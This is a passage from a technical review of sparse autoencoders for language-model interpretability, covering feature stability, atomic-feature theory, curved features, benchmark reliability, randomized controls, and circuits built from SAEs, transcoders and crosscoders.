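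To test whether latents are atomic, the group trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

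Large dictionaries contain many latents that look like compounds, but this doesn't show that the model computes with the parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the test used neither activations nor interventions. Absorption could also account for some of the parts. A latent for Einstein that had absorbed "starts with E" would have that direction in its decoder, even if the model had a single feature for Einstein. Leask's group concluded that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and recommended trying several.

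### Do latents recur when training starts again?

An SAE begins training with random weights, set by a number called a seed. If its latents were the model's own units, training with a different seed should produce the same ones. Estimates of the overlap vary a good deal. Shi and colleagues report that in a control experiment by Leask's group, 94% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 matched a latent from a second run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Other early work found that SAEs trained on the same model and data could learn substantially different latents.

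In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents had a match in nearly every run, a smaller group had one in almost none, and few fell in between.

Removing stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though the group removed four unstable latents for every stable one. It used that ratio because unstable latents are active less than half as often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a substring 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, which more often responded to phrases or meanings.

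Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions from one run span a space that closely matches the space spanned by those from another, although the individual directions differ. They attribute this to each SAE learning different axes for the same region. In a synthetic test with known features confined to a few dimensions, SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features. The match in GPT-2 is less striking than it sounds because the unstable directions effectively fill about 60% of the available dimensions.

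Stability depends heavily on how many latents are active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, after training on a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. The paper also uses six statistics from a single run to predict which latents will recur. Given one stable and one unstable latent, these statistics rank the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. Researchers could therefore flag doubtful latents without training dozens of dictionaries.

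Stable latents are more useful because a description of one is likely to apply to the next dictionary. But every run in these experiments had the same objective, so if absorption always lowers the loss for "short", a "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on "short" could recur in all 96 dictionaries. Stability can also come from shared starting points. Shi and colleagues describe a method whose dictionaries seemed unusually stable because every run began from the same initial directions. The advantage disappeared when the runs began independently.

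### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a fixed set of features may exist, and that small dictionaries find only the most common ones. Splitting and instability have led many researchers to doubt that such a set exists. Peng et al. assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atoms", whose directions are separated enough that the strength of each atom can be recovered. They then ask what a dictionary with too few latents would learn.

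Their example is someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word, "sidewalk-tree", would be efficient for describing that scene but wouldn't work for a tree on its own. Separate words for "sidewalk" and "tree" are useful in more scenes, so a good small vocabulary should contain many of the same words as a large one.

Formally, list the atoms from most to least common, and let *pᵢ* be the probability that atom *i* is active. A dictionary of *m* latents with close to the lowest possible error contains an approximate copy of atom *i* if

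*pᵢ* ≥ *C*(*p*ₘ₊₁ + *p*ₘ₊₂ + … )

where *C* is a constant. In words, the atom must be common compared with all the atoms beyond the *m*-th put together. This requires the right number of active latents, and each atom must sometimes occur without any given other one. The guarantee is modest. If *pᵢ* falls as 1/*i*², it covers a number of atoms proportional to the square root of *m*, although simulations recovered many more. A second theorem covers general features with specific ones beneath them. It guarantees latents that are active at the right times, but their directions may still be mixtures.

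Under the theory, latents in a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones, and a general latent lost to splitting should eventually return. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

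General latents sometimes returned as dictionaries grew. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one responded to nearly all inputs starting with "a". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent responded to only 24% of inputs starting with "ab" and 34% of those starting with "ap". More specific latents responded to the rest, and their directions contained some of the general latent's direction, as in absorption. At much larger sizes, the dictionary again had a good latent for "a". This dip at intermediate sizes disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, so much of the splitting may come from allowing too few active latents.

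This is the best evidence so far that SAE latents are more than products of a particular dictionary size. It is consistent with the finding that larger dictionaries add new latents and compounds, since they can still keep most of the old ones. But the match threshold of 0.7 allows two "matching" directions to be 45 degrees apart, and no experiment tested whether the models use these directions. Embedding models may also differ from models that predict text. Shi and colleagues report that in a benchmark on two text-predicting models, increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents worsened absorption in every design except the Matryoshka SAE. The theory could explain this if those dictionaries were still too small or too sparse for the general latents to return, but nobody has tested that.

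### What if a feature is a curve?

All of these tests assume that a feature has one direction. But days and months seem to lie on circles, and some quantities may lie on longer curves. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues examined a language model that counts characters. The model represents the count as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions, and manipulates that curve. A dictionary's latents break the curve into pieces.

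Suppose an SAE has to rebuild points on a circle with one latent active at a time. Each latent can only produce points along its own direction, so it closely matches only the points on the circle near that direction. Keeping every error below 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. If two latents can be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild every point exactly.

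Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature varies in *d* dimensions, the SAE may use only *k* latents for it, and *k* is less than *d*, then reaching an error of ε at radius *t* takes at least

*C*(*t*/ε)^((*d* − *k*)/*k*)

latents, where *C* does not depend on ε. They also prove that the L1 penalty favors extra latents even when the existing ones can already rebuild the feature. A point halfway between two perpendicular directions needs latent values that add up to 1.41 times the radius, while a latent pointing straight at it needs a value equal to the radius. The second proof does not cover TopK.

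In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a small group of latents that together span a whole shape and a set in which each latent covers its own region. They found that SAEs learn a fragmented mixture of the two, which they call dilution. According to Shi and colleagues, the experiments covered five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding more latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape long after they outnumbered the dimensions it occupies. To represent years, most dictionaries had some latents for the decade and others for the final digit. Someone reading the latents' descriptions one by one could easily miss that they belong to a single ordered quantity.

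Such shapes could also distort the scaling results. An SAE may lower its error more by adding a latent to a common curve it already covers than by adding one for a rare new concept. This effect is limited for a circle. If one latent is active at a time, the benefit of adding another is inversely proportional to the cube of the number already there, so even a circle a million times as common as the rare concept would get only about 190 latents. A shape with more dimensions could get far more. In ten dimensions, where the squared error falls roughly as *N*^(−1/5) with *N* latents, the same calculation gives about 26,000, ignoring constants. Nobody knows whether models have many features of this kind, but if they do, a dictionary could have far more latents than the number of features it has found.

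Each circle may be made up of several features rather than one. The month circle that Prieto and colleagues found in their small networks came from twelve separate but correlated features. If so, a dictionary with twelve month latents would have found the right units. Llama-3.1-8B's behavior changes abruptly between neighbouring days, which supports this interpretation, at least for weekdays. A model may also have a neat circle without using it. GPT-2 small has clean circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly and 10 of 144 about months. The character count seems harder to explain as a set of separate features, since the model manipulates the curve itself.

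For features with several dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi propose giving each unit of the SAE a small subspace, called a group here, instead of one direction. The SAE activates a few groups on each token, and an extra penalty removes dimensions that a group does not need. On Mistral 7B, they selected the units that respond to month names. The top two of 8 groups accounted for 67% of the groups' activity, while the top 12 of 77 ordinary latents accounted for 28% of the latents' activity. The months formed a complete ring within a single group. On GPT-2, the new design reduced absorption and was better at predicting members of a concept family from a few numbers, but its reconstructions were worse.

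Another approach is to keep an ordinary SAE and group its latents afterwards. Shi and colleagues report that statistics on which latents are active together separated the groups for colors, days and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B, while comparing the latents' directions did not. Neither approach determines how many features the model has. A subspace that contains the whole ring of months is the right unit if the model treats the month as one variable, but it merges twelve features if the model has a separate one for each month.

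## How can success be measured without knowing the answer?

Nobody has a complete list of any language model's features to check a dictionary against. Researchers instead use artificial data built from features they chose, or study game-playing models whose knowledge they can partly specify. For ordinary language models, they rely on indirect scores. An SAE can do well on many of these scores without having found the model's features, so a score means little unless it is compared with that of a deliberately weakened SAE.

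### Artificial data

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and average number of active latents. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance. But only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent, and the other two designs also found almost none. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same data, so the activations contained enough information to find them.

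High explained variance does not require the true directions, as a rough calculation shows. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the activation's projection onto that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times on whatever is left would leave only about a tenth of the original squared length, although an SAE's one-step encoder cannot search this way.

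The test also has unusually little room for its features. By the compressed-sensing estimate *k* log(*d*/*k*), with constants omitted, they need about 100 dimensions, which is all the test provides. The earlier example of a million features with 100 active needed about 920 of the 4,096 dimensions in a typical model. Designs that fail this test may therefore still work on language models.

In a second version, the features varied widely in frequency, as they probably do in text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This fits the finding in Claude 3 Sonnet that a concept's chance of having its own latent depends on how often it occurs.

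*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data that is more like language. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which a more specific feature can be active only if its parent is. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because real dictionaries are probably also smaller than the set of features they are meant to capture.

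Recovery was much better than in the crowded test, though still imperfect. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when features were active, despite relatively poor reconstruction. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the information was available in the activations. An SAE that chooses its latents one at a time, by matching pursuit, reconstructed the activations best but matched the features poorly. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its latents got worse, which suggests that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

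Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs rather than the hypothesis that features are directions, since their data satisfies that hypothesis by construction. Their experiment shows that SAEs can fail even when the hypothesis holds, but it cannot show that the hypothesis holds in language models, where curved features could cause further failures. Artificial data also depends on guesses about how many features a model has and how they are related.

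### Chess and Othello

Models trained on board games allow a partial check, because some of what they represent is known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used two small transformers trained to predict moves, one in chess and one in Othello. The models were given only lists of moves, never the board, but linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from their activations, so the models must compute those positions from the moves.

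The group listed properties such as "there is a knight on f3", one for each combination of piece and square, for a total of 768 in chess and 128 in Othello. For each property, they found the latent that detected it best and took that latent's F1 score. The average of these scores is the SAE's coverage. A second measure, board reconstruction, tests whether the latents together reveal the position. For this, the group selected every latent that indicated some property with at least 95% precision on 1,000 games, then used those latents to reconstruct boards from 1,000 other games and checked the results.

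| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs captured most of the board, but seldom with one latent per property. For example, a latent for a common arrangement of several pieces would help reconstruct the board but score poorly on coverage. That would be a fault only if the model represents each piece separately. The researchers chose the list of properties, and although probes can successfully read out separate pieces, the model may not use those pieces as its units.

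### Eight measures for language models

Text has no board to reconstruct, so *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures, each testing something a good dictionary should be able to do.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well when the reconstruction replaces the activation? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model use a latent's description to predict which passages activate it? |
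| Sparse probing | Can a classifier detect a labeled concept from only a few latents? |
| Absorption | Do specific latents take over from the general latent for a word's first letter? |
| RAVEL | Can copying latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" change the country the model gives for Paris, but not the language? |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing latents remove knowledge of biology but preserve other knowledge? |
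| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | If a classifier for profession has also learned gender, can removing the gender latents correct it? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing the latents for one class harm the classifier for that class more than the others? |

The group trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and the designs' ranking depended on the measure. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, the Matryoshka SAE came fifth and the original ReLU design came last. But with 40 to 200 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE was best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. With more than 200 active latents, the ReLU design gave the best result of all on single-latent probing.

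Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and descriptions but worsened SCR scores for most designs other than the Matryoshka SAE. TPP and RAVEL scores were best with more than 400 active latents, far more than researchers normally allow. Results also depended on the language model: the Matryoshka design's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. The group advises against combining the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

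### Which measures are reliable?

Disagreement between measures is useful only if each one measures something real. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six measures, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin first scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, then used the spread to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be to tell them apart from a single run of each.

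| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chance alone could thus make two SAEs' TPP scores differ by most of the average score. More seriously, TPP and SCR scores computed by removing 500 latents both fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

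Chanin then used the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* to check whether the scores track recovery of the true features. At the usual setting of 10 latents, TPP had almost no correlation with how closely the decoder directions matched the true ones. SCR did correlate there, but it ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above a perfect dictionary Chanin had built from the true features. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64. Sparse probing tracked the true features reasonably well, but its scores neared the maximum too early. Almost every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features from 16 latents, although the average cosine similarity between latents and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

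Even the better measures often can't reliably distinguish between SAEs that differ by the small design changes researchers usually want to compare. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On several of the other scores, including TPP with 10 latents, a different variant came out best in each of the three training runs.

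The audit weakens the SCR and TPP evidence for the Matryoshka design, but not the design's lead on sparse probing or its F1 score on artificial data. Chanin could not test automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features because both need real language. The low noise in these two metrics shows only that their scores are repeatable.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov's group tested what the scores mean by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three controls. The table gives their results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

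| SAE | What training can change | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and the decoder within limits | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | The encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The decoder and the activation threshold | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the soft-frozen control, each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The control's descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these measures do not guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

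That conclusion is sound, but the controls are less random than they may seem. A latent's description depends on when the latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both controls that restrict the decoder still train the encoder, so their latents can respond to real concepts. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents had description scores above 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

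The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. The direction can then be 0.8 times the random one plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training, so it can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02. The group calculates that the permitted range has almost no chance of containing any given feature, but this does not rule out a partial match. Partial matches cannot explain the whole RAVEL score, however, because it fell only to 0.68 when the researchers raised the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a turn of at most 18 degrees.

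Chance can also raise scores. Sparse probing picks the latent that best fits a concept, and among 73,728 random latents some will fit fairly well. RAVEL learns which latents to copy, so it can combine many poorly aligned ones. Its score averages how often the edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves others unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. At layer 19, the fully trained SAEs and all the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the measure is of very little use there.

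No single control matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder came close on probing but fell well behind on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two models and several designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The controls therefore do not show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, but they do mean that a probing score of 0.72 should be compared with a control's 0.69 rather than with the 0.5 that guessing would give.

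### SAEs on random transformers

Another control randomizes the language model rather than the SAE. Bricken's group had got mixed results with their shuffled one-layer transformer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, descriptions of latents scored about as well for randomized models as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores dropped to near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh noise, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

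One explanation is that random weights preserve structure already in the text. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse strengths *z*. An SAE could correctly recover those strengths even though the model has learned nothing. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues' experiments with small random networks suggest that these steps may even make activations look sparser. The group leaves open which effect matters more.

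A different measure did separate the trained models from the randomized ones. For each latent, the group calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, latents mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. The chess and Othello results fit this pattern. SAEs on random models scored far worse than SAEs on trained models at these games, where a model has to compute the board position because it does not appear in the list of moves.

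### Changing an answer with few edits

A stricter test limits how many latents an edit may use. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* applies this test to GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Three attributes describe each sentence: the indirect object's name, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two names comes first.

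The researchers first built a dictionary from labels as a standard for comparison. Its direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. To change Mary to another name, they subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for the new name. In general, these edits led the model to the same answer as replacing the whole activation in over 80% of cases, so a good sparse dictionary exists for this task.

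For an SAE, the test starts with the activation *a* from one sentence and the activation *a*′ from a sentence that differs only in the attribute to change. A search then removes latents active in the first and adds latents active in the second, up to a fixed number of changes, to bring *a* as close as possible to *a*′. The researchers then check whether the edited activation makes the model produce the same answer as *a*′ does. The search can choose different latents for each sentence and ignores their descriptions, so the test does not penalize an SAE for using concepts that nobody has named.

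With two to six edits, SAEs trained on sentences of this type could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. They did worse than the labeled dictionary but much better than SAEs trained on the same sentences with frozen random decoders. Limiting the number of edits makes it harder for many badly aligned directions to add up to the right change, so learned directions matter here, though they may not for RAVEL.

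However, SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more edits to have a clear effect, and performed about as well as the frozen SAEs trained on the task. The comparison is not quite fair, because the frozen SAEs had the advantage of task-specific data and the researchers did not tune any of the SAEs extensively. Still, learned directions have helped in this test only when the SAEs were trained on a narrow task, and most published dictionaries are trained on general text.

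The labeled dictionary also revealed features that the SAEs had missed. At one point in the model, the indirect object and the repeated name both affect the answer, but SAEs found latents for many indirect objects and few repeated names. The directions for the repeated names were slightly shorter. When the researchers scaled down the indirect-object directions, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. A small difference in length can therefore cause an SAE to miss a feature that the model uses.

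### When would a feature count as recovered?

A combination of tests could provide strong evidence that an individual latent matches a true feature, though no single score is enough. First, the latent should reappear when training is repeated from different random weights. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls consistency between runs a prerequisite for finding the true features, because dictionaries that differ cannot all be correct.

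The latent should also be active whenever the feature is present and inactive otherwise, on text not used to choose its description. The "starts with S" latent that misses "short" would fail this test. The same search for the best latent should give clearly worse results in an equally large SAE with a frozen encoder, and on a randomized transformer. If it doesn't, the match may come from chance or from the text itself.

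A latent can detect a feature well even if the model doesn't use that feature, as Shi and colleagues point out. Changing the latent, or a small group of latents fixed in advance, should therefore alter the model's answers as predicted and leave unrelated answers alone. The edit should work nearly as well as one using a direction built from labels, and better than an equally small edit in a frozen-decoder SAE.

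Passing these tests would support a claim about one feature, not the whole dictionary. To evaluate the dictionary, researchers would have to test a random sample of latents, including those with dull or puzzling descriptions, and report the share that passed. Even if every sampled latent passed, the result would not account for features that have no latent. Researchers can estimate how many features a dictionary design tends to miss by testing it on artificial features they already know, but the estimate is reliable only to the extent that those features resemble the model's own.

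## Can it show how a model computes?

A dictionary for one layer shows what the model represents there, but not how it computed those features or how it uses them. If a "Paris" latent is active at one layer and a "France" latent at a later one, the first may have caused the second, or both may depend on something earlier. For some families of yes-or-no tasks, according to Shi and colleagues, a network of fixed depth also needs more width to compute all the answers than a single layer needs to store them. To trace these causes, researchers have tried to link latents into circuits, which are networks of causes and effects behind a particular behavior.

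Descriptions of latents do not supply these links, because they are usually based on the text that activates the latent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) instead used the model's weights to calculate which output tokens each latent promotes. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, only about a quarter of latents promoted a coherent group of tokens, though this share depends on the thresholds chosen. Removing one of these latents from Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of matched size. The remaining latents may still matter, but only through their effects on other parts of the model.

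### Circuits built from SAE latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer. They trained their own SAEs for Pythia-70M and used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B. At each site, they rewrote the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus whatever it missed. This sum equals the original activation, so the model behaves as before, but the researchers can measure the effect of each latent.

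Suppose the model has to continue "The teacher" with "is" or "are", and let *m* be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent's effect is the change in *m* when it takes the value it would have on "The teachers" while the input stays the same. Running the model again for every latent would be too slow, so the group estimated

effect ≈ (slope of *m*) × (value on "The teachers" − value on "The teacher")

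If a latent's value rises from 0 to 2 and the slope is 0.5, its estimated effect is 1. To make the estimate more accurate, the researchers averaged the slope at ten points between the two values. They kept the latents and errors with large effects as the circuit's nodes, then estimated each node's influence on the others in a similar way.

To test a circuit, they held every node outside it at its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. This score, called faithfulness, is 1 for the intact model and 0 when every node is at its average. About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the behavior, while accounting for half of it with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage, because the group's "neurons" include coordinates of the residual stream, which has no preferred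 axes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the opposite position.

Smaller circuits gave a readable account of how the models complete "The girl that the teacher sees", where the verb must agree with "girl". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote a matching verb. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the information about the subject to the end of the clause. But these circuits, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behavior depended on nodes outside them.

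### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used circuits to repair classifiers without any labels for what was wrong with them. They trained the classifiers on Pythia and Gemma activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers could succeed by detecting gender. The group found each classifier's circuit, read descriptions of its latents, and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. They removed 55 of the 67 latents in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit.

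The table shows how often each classifier's answers matched profession and gender on a balanced test set, where 50% on gender is chance.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random latents removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Irrelevant latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
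| Irrelevant latents removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

After retraining, the edited classifiers matched those trained on balanced data. Removing the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender bias in Pythia raised accuracy on profession to only 75.5%, even though the group used the balanced labels to choose those neurons.

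The edit worked, but the task may have been too easy to show that the edit needed a circuit. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that removing ten latents from the SAE on Pythia's token embeddings, before the model has computed anything, gave an accuracy of 85.6%. Without an SAE, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training text and using an earlier layer gave 93.7%. A harder test would use a cue that the model has to compute, such as whether a statement is deceptive, because deleting particular words would not remove it.

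### What the errors contribute

Marks and colleagues included reconstruction errors as nodes in their circuits. These error nodes have no description, so every path through one contains a step that nobody can interpret. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that the errors in the Pythia SAEs accounted for 1% to 15% of the activations' variance. Yet removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the models' performance and limited how faithful even a large circuit could be. Removing only the MLP and attention errors did less harm.

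*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* looked for the cause in Gemma 2 2B, using sentences with relative clauses. It first found that average faithfulness can be misleading. When the model gives one verb only slightly more probability than the other, the score's denominator is near zero and the score can become enormous. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, average faithfulness fell from 0.83 to 0.53 when it included only sentences on which the model was confident. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on many of the others.

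They then replaced the residual stream's errors at the last token with their averages, in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought it back to between 0.75 and 0.85, so the errors seem to have mattered mainly because they helped the model compute those latents. Inserting the errors from a sentence with a different subject moved the model towards the other verb form, which suggests that the errors carry specific information, and that removing them does more than give later layers unfamiliar inputs. That information might include features that earlier SAEs missed, or partial results that no single layer represents fully.

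### Transcoders

Even without errors, SAE latents don't give a general account of how latents before an MLP affect latents after it. An earlier latent influences a later one through very many neurons, and how much each neuron responds to a small change depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this latent activates a certain later latent, but not whether English surnames also activate it or whether Polish surnames always do.

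A transcoder replaces the whole block. It has the same parts and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but it learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each latent now stands for a step in an imitation of the MLP, and it writes its decoder direction straight into the residual stream, where later transcoders read it. The direct influence of latent *s* on latent *t* in a later layer is therefore a product of two factors:

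influence = *f_s* × (*d_s* · *e_t*)

The first factor is the value of *s* on this input. The second is the inner product of *s*'s decoder direction and *t*'s encoder direction, which is the same for every input.

For example, suppose the decoder directions for Polish and English surnames are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and a later latent has the encoder direction (1, 0.5). The fixed weights are then 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 for Polish surnames and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for English ones.

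| Name in the text | From the Polish latent | From the English latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalski | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 3 |
| Smith | 0 × 1 = 0 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 2 |

If the later latent's bias is −1, its value is 2 on the first name and 1 on the second. Someone who studied only "Kowalski" would conclude that it depends on Polish surnames, but the fixed weights show that English surnames activate it too. The example ignores normalization between layers. If the information comes from another token, its influence also depends on how strongly an attention head attends to that token.

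The same kind of product can link a latent to the model's vocabulary. For one latent in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which tokens would activate it most directly, and got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without looking at any text, they could tell that the latent responds to surnames. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, so the transcoder's better view of computation did not seem to make its latents harder to interpret.

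### Latents that span several layers

A model may build up a feature over several layers, and separate dictionaries may then contain several copies of it or miss the early stages. A crosscoder uses one set of latents for many layers. For activations *x*₁ to *x_L*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*E*₁*x*₁ + *E*₂*x*₂ + … + *E_L x_L* + *b*)

and rebuilds each layer *l* as *D_l f*, plus a bias. A latent has a different direction in each layer but only one value. This makes it possible to follow a feature through the model, and researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models. But the value already includes information from the later layers, so a crosscoder of this kind can't show how earlier layers produced them. The proportions in which a latent contributes to each layer are also fixed, even if the model sometimes computes the feature early and sometimes late.

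Cross-layer transcoders respect the order of computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, and on an 18-layer research model. Each latent contributes only to the MLP outputs of the layer it reads from and later ones:

MLP output at layer *l* ≈ *D*₁→*ₗ f*₁ + *D*₂→*ₗ f*₂ + … + *Dₗ*→*ₗ fₗ*

Here *f*₁ lists the values of the latents that read from layer 1, *f*₂ those that read from layer 2, and so on. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for the research model had 10 million, with 88 active and an error of 11.5%.

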